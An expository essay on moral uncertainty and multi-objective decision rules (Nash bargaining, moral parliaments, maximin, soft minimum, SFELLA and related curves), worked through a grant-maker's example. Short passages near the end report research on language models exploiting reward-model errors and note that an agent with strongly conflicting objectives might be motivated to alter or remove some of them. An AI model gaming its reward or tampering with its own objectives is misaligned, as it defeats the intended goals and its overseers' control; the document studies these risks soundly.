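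The Nash rule guarantees that removing an option you wouldn't have chosen won't change your choice, but only if the fallback stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to calculate the fallback from the Pareto frontier. Someone who normalises scores can use the frontier in the same way, so neither approach has an advantage here.

The choice of fallback helps set an implicit exchange rate between the theories. For small changes around the selected option, the Nash rule weighs the theories just as someone with an exchange rate would. At equal credence, that rate is the option's humans-only gain over the fallback divided by its all-species gain. When the rule selects cash transfers with a fallback of (−50, 0), the rate is 10/60, or about 0.17, which is below the 0.2 at which disease eradication takes over. When it selects disease eradication with a fallback of no grant,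 the rate is 9/15, or 0.6. For a given option, an all-species unit counts for less when the fallback's all-species score is lower.

Suppose Abdullah keeps the fallback's humans-only score at 0 and lowers its all-species score. Disease eradication wins until that score reaches −30, lotteries between disease eradication and cash transfers win from −30 to −40, and cash transfers win below −40. If he chose a fallback of (15, −10), the leaflets would win. So he can make any of the three serious applications win by choosing a suitable fallback, just as he could by choosing a suitable *k*.

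Defending a fallback may still be easier than defending a rate, because a rate compares units on two different scales, while a fallback can be a single outcome that both theories score, such as making no grant. If Abdullah had a good reason to measure gains from that outcome, he would not have to compare the theories' units. But it is hard to think of one, because neither form of utilitarianism gives inaction any special status. This fallback also gives every theory a veto, since no option may score below it on any theory. If you have 1 per cent credence in a theory that scores every alternative below doing nothing, you must do nothing. So instead of justifying a rate, Abdullah has to justify a starting point, and his decision depends on it just as much.

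### One decision or several

The answer also depends on which decisions you make together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but reducing extinction risk is much better than supporting the homeless. On the common-sense theory, supporting the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but killing one is much worse than letting two die.

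| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Suppose Jenny makes both choices together, with a fallback of (−10, −10), each theory's lowest score on the Pareto frontier. She then lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 19 above the fallback on each theory. She follows each theory on the issue that has higher stakes according to that theory.

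But if Jenny takes the choices separately, each has only two options, and the theories disagree about which is better. If the fallback is the lowest score on each theory, the Nash rule selects a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. So she tosses one fair coin to decide about killing and another to decide about the money. Her expected scores are (0, 0), when she could have had (9, 9).

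Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this heavily against the rule. Nobody can plan a whole life as one decision, and any smaller grouping of choices seems arbitrary. They say that maximising expected choiceworthiness has no directly analogous problem, as long as the theories treat the two issues as separable. That is true if Jenny has a fixed exchange rate. If she equalised the theories' ranges within each choice, each choice would be an exact tie, but (9, 9) would win if she took the two choices together. The advantage therefore comes from having an exchange rate, and someone without one can't use that advantage to argue against bargaining.

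Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma with their parliament. If it meets for each small decision, you may make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series you could have made. If it meets once to plan your whole life, nobody can work out what it would decide. They recommend using the parliament where that seems intuitively appropriate, for example when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear.

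Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) suggest a more definite answer in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, which is that your options are the plans you can now decide on. Jenny knows about both choices and can decide about the killing and the money together, so she should consider all four combinations, and (9, 9) wins. If she had learned about the money a week after deciding whether to kill, she would have had to make the first choice by itself, and the original problem would have returned.

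### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

James wants to divide a fixed budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. He has some credence in a theory on which reducing poverty is enormously better, and the rest in a theory on which improving animal welfare is enormously better. Suppose each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its preferred cause receives, and both scores are at their lowest if bargaining fails. If James has credence *p* in the first theory and gives a share *s* of the budget to poverty, the Nash product is *s*^*p* × (1 − *s*)^(1 − *p*). This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so if he has 60 per cent credence in the first theory, he gives 60 per cent of the money to poverty.

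Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that many people in James's position want to split their money. Maximising expected choiceworthiness tells him to give it all to one cause unless the two are exactly tied, in which case any split is as good as any other. (It can favour splitting if further donations to a cause do less and less good, but here they don't.)

But James could instead toss a weighted coin, with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to poverty and a 40 per cent chance of giving everything to animals. The expected scores are the same as for the split, so the Nash rule ranks the two equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their money would be just as happy with the coin. They consider the reply that if many donors tossed such coins, their money would end up divided between the causes anyway, but they would rather settle what one uncertain person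 should do before turning to how donors can coordinate. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd isn't sure he finds the coin implausible.

The indifference arises because the rule averages each theory's scores over the possible facts before it multiplies them. This makes it risk-averse about which theory is true, but not about what will happen. Suppose the fallback is (0, 0), one project is certain to score 5 on both theories, and another has an even chance of scoring 10 on both or 0 on both. Both projects average 5 on each theory, so their products are equal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the rule therefore does nothing to favour actions that are safe on every theory over gambles that could be disastrous on every theory.

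Even the caution about theories can be odd. In one of their examples, one act has an even chance of scoring (2, 1) or (1, 2) on two theories, while another is certain to score (2, 1). With a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash rule prefers the uncertain act because its expected score is 1.5 on each theory. The geometric mean of its expected scores is therefore 1.5, against about 1.41 for the other act. Yet whichever way the chance falls, the uncertain act scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, just as the rejected act does.

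A preference for lotteries breaks the independence axiom, as multiplying scores did in the earlier example. If James has equal credence in his two theories, the product is zero when he gives everything to either cause, but positive when he tosses a coin between them. The rule therefore isn't expected choiceworthiness with a hidden exchange rate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this violation as an objection, because any genuinely different rule has to break at least one axiom of expected utility theory.

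Newberry and Ord think that a readiness to compromise is an advantage of their parliament. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two theories. No combination of credences and exchange rate makes the third option the best in expected choiceworthiness, although many people would prefer it to an option that is barely acceptable on one of their theories. The Nash rule selects the third option if lotteries are unavailable and the fallback is (0, 0). If lotteries are available, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, a fair coin flip between the first two options has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), and the rule selects it over the certain compromise, even though the flip always results in one of the extreme options.

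### How far it resists fanaticism

Bargaining does better against fanaticism, because the Nash rule selects the same option even if you multiply an improbable theory's scores by a billion. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it isn't completely immune. Suppose common sense has 99 per cent of your credence and gives two options scores of 1 and 0. A theory on which insect suffering matters more than anything else has the other 1 per cent and gives them 0 and 1. If the fallback scores −200 on common sense and 0 on the insect theory, the insect option wins. As in real negotiations, the side with far more to lose from a breakdown is in a weak position, and here that outweighs a credence of 99 per cent. Whether this could happen in practice again depends on how you choose the fallback.

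In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of cases like Jenny's and James's. They thought the most plausible defence of bargaining concerned fanaticism. Their 2024 article is less negative. As Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, the bargaining approach is "not obviously superior" to expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

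### Giving each theory its own money

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, is more enthusiastic about bargaining and describes it informally. You imagine a representative for each theory and divide your money and time between them in proportion to your credences. They can spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. Lloyd calls his version the property rights theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues call theirs Moral Marketplace Theory, and use the Nash product to determine which deal the representatives make. The fallback is that each representative spends their own share separately. The product has no exponents for credences because the credences have already determined the shares.

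These proposals are meant to support proportional giving. Lloyd describes a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings, and has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. He thinks she should split the money 60–40. With the fallbacks that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss, the Nash rule can give a different split if a theory's score doesn't rise in proportion to the money. Suppose the health theory's score is the square root of the share that goes to health, and the fallback is the lowest score on each theory. The banker then gives only about 43 per cent to health, because the first part of the money brings most of what that theory could gain. If each theory's representative instead owns a share of the money equal to the banker's credence in that theory, they start from the 60–40 split and keep it, since any change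 would be worse for one of them.

Bargaining changes how money is split when both theories can gain. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is wrong. Without a bargain, the theories' representatives would give half of her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two donations would cancel out. Suppose that, on each theory, spending all her savings on its preferred charity scores 10, on the opposing charity −10, and on malaria nets 3. Both theories then score the nets at 3 and the even split at 0, so Jane should spend all her savings on nets.

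Two representatives can still gain from a smaller deal when one has far more money than the other, though Plant thinks the richer one might refuse to compromise, leaving each to spend alone. If Jane had 80 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, separate spending would score 6 on that theory and −6 on anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would refuse to give everything to malaria nets, because that would score only 3 on total utilitarianism. But if the two representatives gave 60 per cent to fertility and 40 per cent to nets, the scores would be 7.2 and −4.8, which is better for both. Maximising the Nash product would give slightly more to nets, about 44 per cent.

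Some large donors already split their giving between moral outlooks. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, which carries out the giving plans of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars. Its policy of "worldview diversification" puts some resources behind each of several worldviews, which can differ on factual questions as well as moral ones. The policy shows that splitting appeals to large donors, but not that they split in proportion to their credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the stated rationale "somewhat imprecise". Plant adds that even a donor who is certain of one theory may have reason to diversify, if the first donations to each cause do the most good.

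The appeal of proportional splitting might also be a bad habit. Lloyd mentions research on investors choosing between five funds. If four of the funds hold bonds and one holds stocks, many investors put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and if the numbers are reversed, they put four fifths into stocks. He replies that his judgement about the banker holds up much better on reflection than any attraction he feels to dividing money this way when only the facts are uncertain. This is one philosopher's intuition, although Kaczmarek and colleagues say many people share it.

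When there is nothing to divide into shares, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to your credence in that theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw. Suppose 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts. You can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or do nothing, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. You have equal credence in a theory on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe and one on which it counts a quarter as much. The first theory favors saving the canaries and the second favors saving the giraffes, so the lottery's expected scores are 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing scores 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to do nothing, which seems right.

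Often no such deal is possible. Suppose you can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and you have 10 per cent credence in a theory on which you should. The lottery then gives you a 10 per cent chance of having to kill him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose whichever option the lottery is most likely to pick, which here means not pushing. But with two options and no possible deal, this rule picks the option with more credence behind it, so like "my favourite theory" it ignores the stakes.

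Plant hopes that deals over time can make bargaining take the stakes into account again. If one representative thinks that eating meat is seriously wrong and another has no strong view, the second could agree to eat salad in return for more charity work later. People often settle disagreements this way, but it again requires you to consider several decisions together.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also claim that their theory is less demanding than maximizing expected choiceworthiness. George could spend his savings on his dream car or donate them to save a child's life. He mostly believes a common-sense theory that permits either, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must donate. They say that he may donate only the Singer representative's share and spend the rest on the car, because the common-sense representative gains nothing from a deal. But they describe the common-sense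 representative as equally happy either way, so donating everything would be better on Singer's view and no worse on the other. Nash derived his rule partly from the condition that bargainers never settle for an outcome when another is better for one of them and worse for none. Buying the car violates that condition, so the Nash rule can't permit it.

Abdullah can use shares if he can divide his budget and the scores rise in proportion to the money. The fallback would be to spend half on leaflets and half on cash transfers, which scores (15, 5), the same as the even lottery in the table. The representatives would then agree to spend seven ninths of the budget on disease eradication and two ninths on leaflets, for scores of about 16.1 and 7. The rat research doesn't affect this, because neither representative would fund it.

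But suppose that, as in the earlier example, a reviewer raises the humans-only score of the rat research from 0 to 11, making it the humans-only representative's first choice, one unit ahead of cash transfers. If the two representatives failed to agree, half of the budget would go to the rat research, and the fallback would become (−15, 5.5). To prevent this, the all-species representative would agree to spend the whole budget on cash transfers. The humans-only score would rise from 7 to 10, and the all-species score would fall from about 16.1 to 10. Abdullah has not compared the theories' units, but he would have to explain why one theory should do so much better because its representative could fund something terrible by the other's standards.

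## Why avoid a strongly negative outcome on any single objective?

Abdullah could just avoid outcomes that are very bad according to either of his theories, instead of looking for the right balance between them. Smith and colleagues take this approach with their artificial agents. They appeal to caution, to the way biological needs work, to human loss aversion, and to the danger of letting one measure dominate. These arguments are largely independent, and some are much better than others.

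### Caution about the weights

If Abdullah doesn't know how much each theory counts, the one he neglects may matter most. Vegan leaflets (a2) score 20 on the all-species theory but 0 on the humans-only theory, so they would achieve almost nothing if the humans-only theory mattered far more. Cash transfers (a1) score 10 on both, so they do reasonably well either way.

To make this precise, give each objective a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one. An option's weighted sum is then an average of its scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. It equals the lowest score when all the weight is on that objective. With two objectives, where *w* is the weight on the first,

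lowest value of *w* *x*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂ = the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂

If the weights could be anything, an option's worst possible weighted sum is its lowest score. Choosing the option with the best worst case is the maximin rule, best known from John Rawls's work on justice between people. If an all-species unit is worth one humans-only unit, so that *k* is 1, the lowest scores of the four applications are 10, 0, 9 and −50, and cash transfers win.

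*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows that, for AI systems with several objectives, averaging over the possible weights can give a different answer from maximin. Suppose 95 per cent of the possible weightings favour policy A by one unit, and the other 5 per cent, under which both policies do worst, favour policy B by one unit. A is better by 0.9 units on average, but maximin selects B. This proves that unlikely weightings can determine the maximin choice, but not that they should. Someone who can give those weightings a probability of 5 per cent is also not completely ignorant of the weights.

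Caution of this kind may also be permissible without being required. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) discusses a moral principle of aversion to severe uncertainty, which Rowe and Voorhoeve developed for cases where a person can give only a very wide range of probabilities. They argue only that acting on the principle is permissible.

A more serious problem is that if a neglected objective may matter most, that is also a reason to pursue large gains on it. Suppose another project scores 1,000 on the all-species theory and 9.9 on the humans-only theory. Maximin still selects cash transfers, giving up 990 all-species units to avoid losing a tenth of a humans-only unit, which is a terrible choice if the all-species theory matters most.

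Maximin also needs an exchange rate. If *k* is below 0.9, it favors disease eradication (a3) over cash transfers. Oddly, lowering *k* gives the all-species theory more influence here, because it shrinks that theory's positive scores and maximin ranks each option only by its lowest score.

The zero points matter too, although they don't affect a plain sum. With *k* at 1, disease eradication wins if Abdullah subtracts between 1 and 15 from every all-species score, and the leaflets win if he subtracts more than 15. To use maximin, he has to know whether a score on one theory is higher or lower than a score on the other. That is at least as demanding as knowing the exchange rate, because matching two different levels on one scale with two on the other fixes *k*.

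This assumption is easy to miss because the weights are required to add up to one. Suppose Abdullah drops that requirement and lets *k* be any positive number. If he measures totals in humans-only units, the worst cases for a1, a2 and a3 approach 10, 0 and 9, and cash transfers rank first. If he measures the same totals in all-species units, the worst cases approach 10, 20 and 15, and the leaflets rank first. So he can't derive maximin from not knowing the exchange rate unless he has already put the scores on a common scale.

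Even when the scale is settled, knowing the worst weights isn't enough to decide what to do. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for agents that may choose at random, finding the highest expected score they can guarantee on every objective is equivalent to finding the worst weights, meaning those that make the best available weighted sum as low as possible. In one of the paper's examples, three actions score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst weights are one half each, and choosing between the first two actions with equal probability guarantees an expected score of 1.5 on both objectives. But an agent that maximised the weighted sum could also take the first action every time and score 0 on the second objective.

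### A softer minimum

Maximin treats a weighting that puts everything on one objective as just as serious a possibility as equal weights. A less extreme rule also looks for the worst weights, but adds a penalty for moving far from equality. One measure of that distance is relative entropy, which for *n* objectives with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is

*D* = *w*₁ ln(*n* *w*₁) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*n* *w*ₙ)

This is 0 when the weights are equal and rises to ln *n* when one objective has all the weight. An option's value is then the lowest that the following expression can be, over all possible weights:

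*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *θ* *D*

The positive number *θ* sets the size of the penalty. A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan identity, gives this lowest value as

*S* = −*θ* ln[(exp(−*x*₁/*θ*) + … + exp(−*x*ₙ/*θ*)) / *n*]

*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) includes a short proof that *S* is the minimum of the penalised sum. The proof uses weights proportional to exp(−*x*/*θ*), which give lower scores more weight. Substitution shows that, for any other set of weights, the penalised sum equals *S* plus *θ* times the relative entropy of that set from the exponential weights. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are the same, so the sum reaches its minimum, *S*, only at the exponential weights.

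*S* rises as the sum of the exponentials falls. When *θ* = 1, *S* therefore ranks options in the same order as the sum of −exp(−*x*), one of the functions that Smith and his co-authors tested. The table shows this soft minimum for Abdullah's applications, with *k* = 1.

| Application | Lowest score | Soft minimum, *θ* = 1 | Soft minimum, *θ* = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
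| a2, vegan leaflets | 0 | 0.69 | 5.66 | 10 |
| a3, disease eradication | 9 | 9.69 | 11.56 | 12 |
| a4, migraine research on rats | −50 | −49.31 | −43.14 | −25 |

As *θ* falls towards zero, the soft minimum approaches the lowest score, and as *θ* grows it approaches the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for training language models, and shows that for large *θ* it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2*θ*. For disease eradication with *θ* at 10, this gives 12 − 9/20, or 11.55. With *θ* at 1 it gives 7.5, which is below both of the project's scores, so the approximation is too low there.

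Abdullah now has to choose *θ* as well. Cash transfers win if *θ* is below about 1.5, and disease eradication wins if it is higher. Not knowing the exchange rate gives him no reason to prefer one value of *θ* to another. *θ* is also in the same units as the scores, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing *θ* by ten.

In Hashidate's paper, the scores are what one person would get in different possible states of the world. A single utility function measures them all, so they share a common unit. The proof requires only a list of numbers, so it also works for the scores of different moral theories, but someone must first decide that a unit on one theory is worth the same as a unit on another.

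Someone must also decide where each scale's zero is, which is another way of choosing how much a theory counts. With *θ* at 1, for example, adding about 2.2 to every all-species score has the same effect as penalising distance from weights of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of from equal weights.

### Needs that become more urgent

The less water a person has, the more they gain from another litre. Smith and colleagues point out that animals handle many such needs at once by seeking whatever they currently lack most, a kind of regulation biologists call homeostasis. Smith and colleagues think the same principle plausibly extends to safety, belonging, esteem and other human needs.

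This is a good reason to give extra weight to low levels of water, and perhaps of safety or friendship. But it applies to objectives that we measure by how much of something a person has, and Abdullah's scores already measure how good the results are. If severe deprivation is especially bad according to a theory, the theory's scores should reflect that. Under all-species utilitarianism, the step from −50 to −40 is worth exactly as much as the step from 10 to 20, so a rule that gives the first step more weight departs from the theory.

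The analogy is also imperfect because Abdullah has no shared purpose that sets an exchange rate between rival moral theories. Food and water both keep an animal alive, so at any moment there is a rough answer to how much food is worth a litre of water for its survival, even though that rate changes as the animal eats and drinks.

For homeostatic objectives such as body temperature, too much is bad as well as too little. Smith and his co-authors suggest scoring such an objective as the negative of its distance from a target, so a temperature two degrees too high or too low scores −2. To make larger deviations disproportionately urgent, a designer has to apply a curve to these scores and decide how steeply it should fall for temperature compared with hunger.

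### Loss aversion

People tend to be more motivated to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain. Smith and his co-authors make this loss aversion a design principle for agents meant to serve human values. They see Rawls's maximin principle as plausibly a form of loss aversion applied across the members of a society.

But people being loss-averse doesn't show that they should be, or that a machine acting for them should copy it. Whether something counts as a loss often depends on what you compare it with. A salary of $50,000 is a loss to someone who used to earn $55,000 and a gain to someone who used to earn $45,000, even if their lives are now identical. If an agent protected people from whatever they described as a loss, its choices could change when only the description had changed.

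Loss aversion matters more when the objectives are people's own preferences. If losing $1,000 would make Ann more miserable than gaining $1,000 would make her happy, an agent acting for her should take that into account, which it can do in her scores. Putting those scores through a function that magnifies losses would then count her extra misery twice. And if she considers her fear of losses a bias, she may not want the agent to act on it.

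The sum of −exp(−*x*) isn't loss-averse in the strict sense. Adding the same number to every score on every objective multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the function ranks the options, even if it turns all the losses into gains. The function favours balance between objectives, and a psychological finding about gains and losses doesn't support that preference.

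### Keeping one measure from dominating

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent told to maximise reported happiness, for example, might raise the reports without making anyone's life better. Smith and his co-authors suggest that using several objectives could reduce this problem if their measures are "somewhat uncorrelated" and no objective can dominate the others. They say they don't test this.

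*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) describes each objective as a safeguard against the others. An agent pursuing happiness might confine people in a pleasant "gilded cage", but a second objective, human autonomy, would count against this. If the agent simply adds up the scores, enough happiness could still outweigh the loss of autonomy. A rule that gives extra weight to the lowest scores makes that much harder.

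Some evidence comes from training language models. Developers often use a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Hahami and colleagues report that earlier researchers reduced this exploitation by using several reward models and combining their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If eight of ten reward models wrongly give a response a high score and the other two don't, the average will still be high but the lowest score won't.

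However, taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when there are too few reward models or their errors are correlated. Hahami and colleagues explain that this rule ignores every score except the lowest. If all ten models make the same mistake, the lowest score is wrong too. If a single model wrongly gives a good response a low score, the rule rejects it.

These reward models are also all meant to measure the same thing on the same scale. The results support caution about measurement error, but Abdullah's problem is different, because his theories would still disagree if every measurement were perfect. The results do support Smith and his co-authors where several objectives are imperfect measures of one underlying aim. Even then, an agent that maximises the minimum has an incentive to exploit whichever measure is currently lowest, and it doesn't protect anything that all the measures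 leave out.

Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that adding objectives may not make the agent easier to predict, because the number of ways the objectives can combine grows exponentially. They add that if the objectives conflict strongly, the agent might even have an incentive to change or remove some of them.

### Objectives with a veto

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that maximising total utility means giving it everything. Rules that give less weight to high scores protect against this. But they are vulnerable to the opposite problem, an objective with such low scores that it can block almost any option. Some writers call this a negative utility monster.

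Suppose an action leaves one objective at −20 and two others at 0. Under the sum of −exp(−*x*), raising both others to infinity would increase the total less than raising the first by a hundred-millionth of a unit. Smith and his co-authors want this if −20 represents a real emergency. But if the score is that low only because the scale is unsuitable, one objective determines the agent's choices for no good reason.

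*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left-hand room. Under the robot's utilitarian theory, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. Under its duty-based theory, going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000, because that theory gives near-absolute priority to the person in evident danger.

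Maximin sends the robot right, whatever its credence in either theory. Szabo and colleagues therefore call maximin "extremely vulnerable to fanaticism". Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted sum, also sends the robot right if its credence in the duty-based theory is 1 per cent, but not if it is 0.01 per cent. A soft minimum can take credence into account by penalising weights for their distance from the robot's credences instead of from equal weights. But with *θ* at 1, making a theory a hundred times less probable has the same effect as raising its scores by about 4.6, which is negligible against a score of −10,000.

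Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging. The other is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. If the robot has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, the median is the utilitarian score and the robot goes left. But with only two theories, the median rule amounts to "my favourite theory" and likewise disregards the stakes. Ignoring extreme scores removes both the veto and the protection against very bad outcomes.

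Szabo and colleagues assume that scores on different theories are fully comparable, including their zero points. Without that assumption, we can't tell whether the duty-based theory's large scores reflect higher stakes or just a larger scale. Smith and colleagues accept that "setting some kind of relative scale between objectives is unavoidable".

In their later paper, they suggest dividing each objective's scores by their average distance from zero, but don't try it. For Abdullah's three serious applications, this amounts to Leicht's method, so *k* is again about 0.42. If he includes the rat research (a4), *k* falls to 0.2, so a hopeless option affects this rate too.

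### Paralysis

The more objectives an agent has, the more likely any given action is to be bad for at least one of them. Suppose an action has a 5 per cent chance of a bad score on each objective, and these chances are independent. With n objectives, the chance of at least one bad score is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 objectives and 99 per cent for 100. Even if the agent can choose between ten such actions, whose results are also independent, the chance that all ten have at least one bad score is about 94 per cent with 100 objectives.

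If the objectives tend to fail together, fewer actions fail on at least one of them than if the objectives are independent. More actions do if the objectives conflict, so that a good result on one often means a bad result on another. For example, if there are 20 objectives, with a 5 per cent chance of failure on each, and no action fails on more than one, then every action fails on exactly one.

If doing nothing counts as zero on every objective, a strictly cautious agent will usually do nothing. Smith and his co-authors call this decision paralysis and think it may explain why one of the agents in their tests stalled while carrying bottles.

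A soft minimum depends less on the number of objectives, because it weighs one bad score against all the others. With 100 objectives, modest gains on 99 can outweigh a score of −3 on the other. But if an action leaves five objectives at −3, doing nothing is better however much the other 95 gain. Each score of −3 carries a penalty of exp(3), or about 20, so the five together carry slightly more than the total penalty of 100 for doing nothing. A 5 per cent chance of failure on each objective produces five failures on average.

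A designer could make the rule less strict. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes a rule that considers several of the lowest scores together, which makes an agent less conservative than using only the minimum would. A designer could also score inaction as carefully as everything else. If doing nothing would let people die, it should have a very low score on some objectives too, and maximin will then choose the least bad action. This avoids paralysis but requires giving up the idea that inaction is a neutral zero point.

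Smith and colleagues also suggest that paralysis may be "a feature rather than a bug", because it can show when an agent needs human help. Their later paper proposes that the agent ask a human when the cautious rule rejects the plan a plain sum would choose and leaves no other usable plan. The agent needn't ask if both rules lead to the same choice, even if that choice is to do nothing. For example, with *k* at 1, Abdullah would fund disease eradication under a plain sum and cash transfers under maximin. Since cash transfers are a usable plan, he wouldn't need to consult anyone.

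This is a sensible way to direct human attention to cases where caution means giving up a lot, and the answers could help designers adjust the agent's objectives. But the test uses a plain sum, so it needs an exchange rate to detect the disagreement. With 100 objectives, the agent might also have to ask about nearly everything.

There won't always be someone to ask. Human firefighters are about five minutes away from Szabo and colleagues' robot, and if it waits for them, the person in the room on the right will die. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that keeping a human involved is not enough in many of the settings where AI agents make decisions. Wang also argues that agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify when their options are incommensurable, so they may not recognise when they need to ask. And if the objectives really have no exchange rate, the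 human won't know one either. A human can still take responsibility for the choice, which is a good reason to ask if there is time.

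## How do concave functions put this into practice, and what did the tests find?

A concave function is a curve that flattens as it rises. To balance objectives, you put each score through the curve and add up the results. The curve is steepest at the low end, so losing a unit on a low-scoring objective lowers the total by more than gaining a unit on a high-scoring one raises it. If two objectives go through the same curve and two options have raw scores that add up to the same total, this method favours the option whose scores are closer together.

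Matthias Rolf used the method for artificial agents with competing needs. His rule, called MORE (multi-objective reward exponential), replaces each score *x* with −exp(−*x*), the function behind the soft minimum in the previous section. Smith and colleagues proposed four others:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA) adds 1 to Rolf's function. A score of zero then stays at zero and other scores keep their signs, but the agent's choices are the same as under MORE.
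- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) also adds the score itself, so that high scores keep counting.
- Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) follows ELA's curve up to zero and a logarithm above it.
- Squared error based alignment (SEBA) treats two kinds of objective differently. It leaves performance objectives, such as finishing a task, as they are. Alignment objectives measure harm or rule-breaking and can't rise above zero, and SEBA squares these scores and puts a minus sign in front.

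| Rule | A score *x* becomes | Value of a little more *x*, per unit | Exchange rate at −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | *x* | 1 | 1 |
| MORE | −exp(−*x*) | exp(−*x*) | 403 |
| ELA | 1 − exp(−*x*) | exp(−*x*) | 403 |
| LELA | *x* + 1 − exp(−*x*) | 1 + exp(−*x*) | 20 |
| SFELLA | ln(*x* + 1) above zero, 1 − exp(−*x*) otherwise | 1/(*x* + 1) above zero, exp(−*x*) otherwise | 80 |
| SEBA | *x* for performance, −*x*² for alignment | 1 for performance, −2*x* for alignment | 6 |

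### The exchange rate inside each curve

The last column gives the number of units on a good objective that are worth one unit on a bad one, when the bad objective is at −3 and the good one is at 3. Under SFELLA, the curve's slope is exp(3), or about 20, at −3 and a quarter at 3. Dividing the first slope by the second gives a rate of about 80. If both scores were 3, the rate would be 1, and at −6 and 6 it would be about 2,800.

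These rates apply only to very small trades, because each trade changes the scores and therefore the rate. To raise the bad score from −3 to −2, an agent using SFELLA would let the good score fall from 3 to about −2.5. It would give up about 5.5 units to gain one, far fewer than the 80 implied by the rate for very small trades.

So the curves still use an exchange rate, but it changes with the scores, and someone has to supply its starting point. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, multiplies each objective's score by a scaling factor before applying the curve. When both scores are close to zero, the exchange rate under ELA, LELA or SFELLA is the ratio of the two factors. The researchers suggest that a person could set these factors or an agent could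 learn them, but they left every factor at 1 in their tests.

The scale also determines how cautious SFELLA is. A loss of 3 units from zero counts about 14 times as much as a gain of 3, but a loss of 0.1 counts only about 10 per cent more than a gain of 0.1. SFELLA therefore comes close to simply adding up an objective's scores when they are all near zero, but gives much more weight to changes in scores that are far below zero.

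### SFELLA and the grant-maker

With the scores as they stand, SFELLA ranks disease eradication (a3) first, with ln 16 + ln 10, or 5.08. Cash transfers (a1) get 2 ln 11, or 4.80, and vegan leaflets (a2) get ln 21, or 3.04. The migraine research on rats (a4) gets about −5 × 10²¹.

For scores of zero or more, adding up the values of ln(*x* + 1) ranks options in the same order as multiplying the values of *x* + 1. SFELLA therefore gives the same ranking as the Nash product with equal credences and a fallback of −1 on each theory. In this example, the products are 160 for disease eradication, 121 for cash transfers and 21 for the leaflets.

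Now suppose Abdullah measures the all-species theory in units a hundred times as large, so that its scores become 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 and −0.5. Cash transfers then win by 2.49 to 2.44. On the original scale, this is the same as moving the all-species fallback from −1 to −100. Adding 100 to every all-species score also makes cash transfers win, by 7.11 to 7.06. Neither change affects how the four applications compare under the theory.

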